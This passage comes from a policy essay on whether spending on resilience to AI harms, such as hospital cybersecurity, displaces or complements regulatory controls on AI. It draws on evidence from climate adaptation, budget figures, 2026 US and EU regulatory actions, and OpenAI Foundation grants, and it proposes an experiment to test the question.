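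The evidence on officials and lobbyists is even weaker. Merk stresses that the German results do not show how policymakers or interest groups would behave. A minister who wants to postpone a carbon tax can cite new flood defences as a reason, even if the defences have not changed any voter's mind.

### Testing the claim for AI

All of this evidence is about the climate. It includes no experiment on whether hearing about AI resilience or safeguards changes support for limits on AI.

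Polls show widespread public concern about AI, which adaptation could reduce. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

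These figures do not measure support for any particular control. Cherry and colleagues note that people tend to favour climate policy in general more than specific measures such as a carbon tax. The same is probably true of AI. Someone who wants slower development may still oppose a law that makes a useful model unavailable. And if most people are already worried, news about resilience may be less likely to alarm them and more likely to reassure them.

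Voters may also trust reassurance less when it comes from someone who profits from it. In another game by Andrews and colleagues, a leader told citizens how much a flood barrier would cost. When leaders quoted the highest possible price, 32% of citizens believed those who had nothing to gain from a high figure, and 20% believed those who could profit from it. An AI company gains from looser controls, so its announcement that society is ready for its next model might reassure people less than the same announcement from a hospital or a fire service.

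An experiment on AI could randomly assign adults to read one of four texts of the same length.

| The text describes | What it adds |
|---|---|
| An unrelated subject | A baseline |
| AI-enabled attacks on hospitals | The effect of hearing about the danger |
| The same attacks and a new fund for hospital security | The effect of announcing protection |
| The same attacks and a trial in which the fund halved the damage | The effect of evidence that protection works |

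Participants would then vote on a law against publishing the weights of models that can break into hospital systems, with a stated cost to consumers. If support fell in the fourth group, participants might be responding to better protection, as a planner would. If it fell as much in the third group, they would be reacting to a budget announcement, the mistake that the moral-hazard hypothesis predicts.

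A second vote could cover a law requiring developers to test their most advanced models for signs that people might lose control of them. Hospital security does not reduce that danger. If support for this law also fell, success against hacking would be weakening protection against a different harm.

The researchers could test whether people act on their answers by giving each participant $10 to keep or to divide between a campaign for AI controls and a charity that improves hospital security. Donations to the charity might rise after the third text without donations to the campaign falling. A design that forced participants to choose between the two, as the Cape Town game did, could not detect this.

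If 64% of people support the first law without reading about protection, the experiment would need about 4,000 people in each group, or 16,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points. The American carbon-tax survey had fewer than 800 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points.

Two additions would make the test more like real politics. The researchers could send half the participants monthly news about the fund and repeat the votes after a year, to see whether alarm fades and complacency grows. They could also show the texts to legislators' staff and ask them to predict the public's votes. If the staff expected support to fall sharply but it barely changed, fear of moral hazard could be holding back useful protection.

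Even then, participants would only have read about the fund. If a government could not afford to secure every hospital at once and chose the order by lottery, researchers could compare opinion in towns whose hospitals were secured early with opinion in towns still waiting.

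## Public budgets, government capacity and company money

Even if no voter changes their mind, adaptation could displace controls by using up resources that controls need. The two policies are more likely to compete for people and time than for public money, because governments pay for them so differently.

### What each policy uses up

Most adaptation to AI needs money and the cooperation of many organisations. To make hospitals harder to hack, a legislature has to vote for the funds, a health ministry has to distribute them, and every hospital has to find engineers. A ban on publishing the weights of certain models needs only a law or an order and a small office to enforce it. Most of the burden falls on developers, who lose sales, and on users, who lose some uses of the models, which makes the ban politically difficult. The treasury may also lose some tax revenue, but this loss doesn't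 appear as a line in the budget.

Cancelling the hospital programme would therefore free very little of what the ban needs. For similar reasons, Warren and colleagues doubted that climate adaptation and mitigation draw on a single budget.

Governments can also make others pay for adaptation, but this causes the same kind of political conflict as a control on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American power grids, transport and other vital systems are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its failures. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks since. They call for safeguards now, before changes become too difficult and expensive. If a government required every utility to be able to run without AI, for example,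 the rule would cost the treasury little but would anger the industry. Ministers might then be less willing to confront AI developers too.

Expertise is probably scarcer than money. Suppose a government employs 30 people who understand how attackers use AI models. Of these, 20 test new models before release and 10 advise hospitals. If ministers double the hospital programme, 10 people have to leave the testing team, even though the two budgets are separate. The government can train more specialists, but that may take years.

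Legislative time is limited too, although this matters less when the policies go through different institutions. A president can restrict a model by executive order while the legislature debates hospital funding.

Cheaper adaptation can lead to more control when the same work serves both. Suppose a team that tests new models would cost $20 million a year. Its results would be worth $15 million a year for setting release rules and $4 million for telling hospitals what to repair. The total is $19 million, so the government does not hire the team and has no basis for the rules. Then repairs get cheaper, and hospitals can act on more of the findings, which are now worth $8 million to them. Safer hospitals make the release rules less valuable, so the results are worth less for setting them, say $13 million. But the total is now $21 million, so the government hires the team and gets the release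 rules as well.

Incident reports can have the same effect. If criminals use a model to enter a hospital's network, a good report shows the developer which safeguard failed and shows other hospitals which software to repair. Spending on testing and reporting is therefore less likely to displace controls than most other spending on resilience is.

### Why climate campaigners distrusted adaptation

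In the 1980s, people who discussed climate policy saw adaptation as an important option. For much of the next two decades, many supporters of emission cuts treated it as a dangerous distraction. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore, then a US senator, called adaptation a kind of laziness and an "arrogant faith in our ability to react in time to save our skins". Critics compared this attitude to that of the religious right, which dislikes sex education because it thinks the lessons encourage the behaviour they are meant to make safer.

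Attitudes later changed. In 2007, Pielke, Prins and colleagues published *Climate change 2007* in *Nature*, with the subtitle "Lifting the taboo on adaptation". The following March, Pielke (2008), in *LA Times on Adaptation*, called the assumption that support for adaptation must reduce support for mitigation "insidious". By September, Gore had changed his mind. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) quotes him telling *The Economist*: "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention."

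Gore said he changed his mind about adaptation because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. That is a good reason to pay for adaptation even if it takes something away from prevention. So neither his change of mind nor the earlier distrust of adaptation is good evidence about whether crowding out happens.

In a letter to The Economist, Pielke argued that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as policymakers saw it as a cost of failing to cut emissions. Flood defences are worth having in any climate, so Pielke wanted to fund them as part of ordinary development. Much AI resilience is similar, because hospitals need secure software and countries need vaccine factories whether or not AI makes attacks easier. A government could pay for both out of its health budget without presenting them as an alternative to controls on AI.

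### Where climate money goes

Adaptation has not taken over climate budgets. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tracked just over $2 trillion of investment in 2024. Mitigation received $1,907 billion, adaptation $64 billion (about 3% of the total), and projects that served both $36 billion.

These figures do not show that mitigation has crowded out adaptation either, because the money for each comes from different sources. Private investors and households within each country provided 60% of mitigation finance, buying solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps that earn or save them money. A family that decided against an electric car would be unlikely to spend the money on a sea wall. Foreign public money paid for more than 60% of tracked adaptation, and domestic public money for about 30%.

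The adaptation figure is also too low. Abraham and colleagues tracked only $3.8 billion of private adaptation in 2024, excluding insurance, and explain that much other private adaptation spending is hard to identify. A company that moves its servers out of a basement may record the cost as building work. Counts of spending on AI resilience would have the same problem, since a bank that improves its fraud checks need not record the expense as adaptation to AI.

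Competition is more plausible within foreign aid, where one ministry may divide a fixed sum between adaptation and mitigation. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tracks the climate finance that developed countries provide to developing ones and the private investment it attracts. Adaptation's share of this total rose from 17% in 2016 to 34% in 2020, then fell to about 25% in 2023 and 2024. Even so, public finance for adaptation rose from $18.8 billion in 2019 to about $32 billion in 2024, by the OECD's figures. Adaptation's share fell after 2020 while mitigation finance grew quickly, by $17.4 billion in 2023 alone, and a few very large projects can shift the split in any year.

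Total development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026), an assessment by the American environmental group NRDC. The United States accounted for 70% of the drop. Many donors have tried to protect climate finance. If they fail, funding for adaptation and mitigation may both shrink, which would make the two look complementary even in ministries where they had competed for the same money.

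### What happened in countries that received adaptation money

A better test is whether a country does less to cut its emissions after it receives money to adapt. *Adaptation Funding and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Djoundourian, Marrouch and Sayour, 2022) compared developing countries that received such funding with those that did not. It measured how each group's emissions changed after the funds were approved, so permanent differences between the countries could not explain the result.

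Carbon dioxide emissions fell in the recipient countries relative to the others, both in total and per person. Carbon intensity, methane and nitrous oxide did not change significantly. When the researchers assigned approval dates at random, the effect disappeared, as expected if the real dates mattered. They call the result a "halo effect", meaning that a country that takes adaptation seriously also becomes keener to cut emissions, rather than complacent, as they had feared it might.

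There are other explanations. A new government might apply for adaptation money and build solar farms in the same year because it cares about the climate. Some adaptation projects also cut emissions directly. Djoundourian and colleagues describe one on a small island in Bangladesh that protected the water supply, trained people for disasters and supplied renewable electricity. The major funds also approved only about $7 billion for adaptation between 2002 and 2019, spread over many countries, so the money is unlikely to have had much effect on national emissions in either direction.

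In *Climate Finance and Emission Reductions*, Gavard and Schoch (2021) studied countries outside the OECD over 20 years and estimated that adaptation finance raised emissions. Public finance for mitigation raised them too, so the adaptation result may not reflect complacency about cutting emissions. Gavard and Schoch suggest that construction and economic growth may be responsible. Dykes and wind farms both take cement and diesel to build.

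The estimated effect is also small. A country's emissions rise by 1.74% for each extra billion dollars of adaptation finance per million tonnes it emits. Taken literally, this means a country that emits ten million tonnes would need $10 billion of adaptation finance for its emissions to rise that much.

Both studies measure emissions, whereas crowding out concerns policy. Emissions can fall in a recession even if the government has abandoned every climate law. Researchers found no link between climate aid as a whole and recipients' climate policies, though the data on both were poor. All this research concerns foreign aid. A rich country that pays for its own AI defences would be making a different choice, and the effect on its controls could also differ.

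### Restrictions in place of resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan worry about the opposite problem, that restrictions on AI companies could displace work on resilience. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments are drawn to restrictions because resilience is harder to organise. The essay is a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's new and unforeseen abilities justify "extraordinary" government action.

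They judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A measure that does all three needs a very strong justification, especially if a less restrictive measure would work.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the costs of such measures would keep growing. Controlling the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is scarce. The main techniques for building AI, by contrast, are widely known. They put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. To keep a dangerous capability from the public for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to models on companies' own servers, and perhaps what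 researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop.

They do accept some controls. They see voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time. They also call export controls on chips modest, but doubt that these do much to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Resilience, by contrast, needs a government that is good at routine work. Congress has to pass laws and provide money. Agencies have to cooperate, build early-warning systems and get information to schools, hospitals and small businesses. Kapoor and Narayanan say that decades of adding procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made the US government bad at this. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

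Restricting AI is easier than funding adaptation to it, because the president can act alone, for example through the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive emergency powers over industry. Restrictions also seem fair to people, because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

A country may rely on a restriction and neglect its defences. If someone then finds a much cheaper way to train models, the restriction fails, and hospitals and power grids are unprepared for attacks.

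Suppose AI-enabled attacks would cost $10 billion a year with no controls or defences. A control prevents 90% of the damage if it works, but has a 20% chance of failing completely. Defences that halve the remaining damage would save $0.5 billion a year if the control works and $5 billion if it fails, or $1.4 billion on average. A government that assumes the control will work counts only the $0.5 billion, so it would reject defences that cost $1 billion. The planner in the earlier examples could make the opposite mistake and relax a control because it overestimated its defences.

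The example shows how restrictions could crowd out resilience, but it is harder to tell whether they do. If Congress would not have funded hospital security even without the restrictions, they displaced nothing, and removing them would leave the hospitals no safer. Kapoor and Narayanan give good reasons why governments prefer restrictions, but they cite no case in which a restriction prevented spending on defences that was otherwise likely.

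### How supporters of controls can reply

Supporters of controls can use part of this argument themselves. If the government is too slow to fund resilience, giving up restrictions now could leave the country with neither. A weak government may do better to start with controls on developers, because only a few can train the most capable models, while tens of thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities need protection.

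The unforeseen abilities that Thompson raises are also hard to address through resilience. Defenders can prepare for attacks they expect, such as fraudulent emails or stolen passwords. But if a new model has a dangerous ability that even its developer has not discovered, defenders may not know what to repair. Delaying the model's release protects people against both known and unknown dangers, though only while the delay lasts.

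Governments can adopt controls through normal lawmaking, as the EU did with its AI Act. A case that Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a warning also shows how legislators can improve a restriction. In 1995, after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

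The law also often places duties on people who are not the wrongdoers. Banks, for example, have to check their customers for money laundering, because a few thousand banks are easier to supervise than everyone who might use an account.

Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that AI developers are a less reliable place to apply controls, because foreign companies and cheaper training let people bypass them. How much this matters depends on how long controls would last. If they last six months and hospitals need five years to prepare, the hospitals will be exposed for four and a half years after the controls fail. In that case, supporters of controls have as much reason as Kapoor and Narayanan to want resilience spending to start immediately.

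### Grants from the OpenAI Foundation

Some money for resilience comes from outside government. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit whose wealth comes largely from its stake in OpenAI. In March 2026, the chair of its board wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medical research, work on jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. That sum included early spending towards a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience.

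By the middle of the year, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme. He lists four areas. The last column of the table sorts them by the definitions of adaptation and controls used so far.

| Area | Planned work | Type of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Detecting outbreaks, protective equipment, air cleaning, treatments | Adaptation |
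| Cybersecurity | Protecting important organisations that have few resources | Adaptation |
| Model safety | Independent testing, checks on models in use, research on alignment | Controls, and testing that serves both policies |
| Young people | Research to guide product standards, schools and families | Some of each |

Some of the money described as resilience spending therefore funds work on controls. Zaremba does not say how much each area will receive, so the $130 million cannot be counted as adaptation.

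An organisation that profits from the spread of AI may prefer remedies that do not slow it down. Neither Taylor nor Zaremba proposes delaying a release or limiting who can have a model. Zaremba writes that resilience is meant to reduce AI's risks so that society can "maximize its benefits".

The commercial incentive could be large. If a company would lose $10 billion in profit from a legislature banning its next model, a $130 million grant programme would pay for itself by making the ban 1.3 percentage points less likely. The foundation owns only part of OpenAI, so it would need a larger reduction to break even. A self-interested funder could therefore have reason to pay for resilience, but this does not show that the foundation acted for that reason.

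In reply, the foundation can point to its work on model safety. An independent tester might find that a model, even one of OpenAI's own, is too dangerous to release. Zaremba also cites the history of electricity as an example of resilience, and that history includes wiring codes and independent safety laboratories. Wiring codes restrict what builders can install, so they are closer to controls than to adaptation.

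The reply is more convincing if the testers are independent. A group that relies on the foundation for next year's budget has a reason to be gentle with OpenAI. Long grants and a guaranteed right to publish would reduce that pressure. Once the foundation publishes its list of grants, outsiders can check how much goes to testing and how much to defences that do not affect release decisions.

Evidence on lobbying is mixed. Pendleton and colleagues note that prominent AI companies recently called for slower development of their own best models and suggested more regulation, which does not fit a simple account in which companies fund resilience to avoid rules. But public statements can differ from private lobbying. TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) used European Commission documents to show that OpenAI had sought weaker provisions in the AI Act while its chief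 executive, Sam Altman, was calling for global regulation.

That lobbying took place years before the foundation's resilience programme, so it is not evidence that grants weaken controls. American disclosure rules also help little, because lobbyists must name the bills they worked on but not which side they took. Better evidence would be a letter in which a company cites its resilience grants as a reason to reject a bill, or a record of legislators changing their position after hearing that argument.

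### Controls and public spending in 2026

Events in the United States after the Knight essay fit its prediction that the executive would act alone. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order says it does not require licences, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

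The framework is mild by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria if it is truly voluntary. The forced withdrawal was much closer to the extraordinary measures they oppose, because it restricted a developer rather than an attacker and needed no new law.

Testing before release could still help defenders if they learn the results. The administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If officials find that a model can break into a common type of hospital software but tell nobody outside the government, the test supports a control but doesn't help hospitals adapt.

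Europe's controls also became stronger. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Enforcement requires inspectors, but fines could bring in more than they cost. Enforcement is unlikely to compete with hospital security for money, though it may compete for engineers who understand both.

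Public spending on resilience is harder to track because much of it falls under health, policing or general cybersecurity, and some of it began before anyone worried about the latest models. In 2021, for example, the US Congress created a programme of cybersecurity grants for state and local governments, worth $1 billion over four years. The grants can protect against AI-enabled attacks, although Congress did not create them in response to such attacks. Pendleton and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that few safeguards had emerged to manage the worst risks of AI, including in vital infrastructure.

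Controls clearly grew in 2026, but it is uncertain whether public spending on resilience grew much. Restrictions may have displaced resilience spending, or the spending may just be slower to arrive, since an executive order takes weeks and a national repair programme takes years. If spending rises and controls tighten again in 2027, that will not refute crowding out, because greater danger can increase both, as it did in the planner's problem.

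To test for crowding out, a researcher would need resilience money that arrived for reasons unrelated to fear of AI. The 2021 grants nearly meet this condition. Each state receives a fixed 1% of the money, and most of the rest depends on population, so Wyoming gets many times more per resident than California. If adaptation crowds out controls, the states with more money per resident should have passed weaker AI laws than their politics and earlier record would predict. Small states also differ from large ones in other ways, which complicates the comparison. A clear drop in controls would be strong evidence of crowding out, but because the grants average less than a dollar a year per American, finding no effect would be weak evidence about a programme a hundred times larger.
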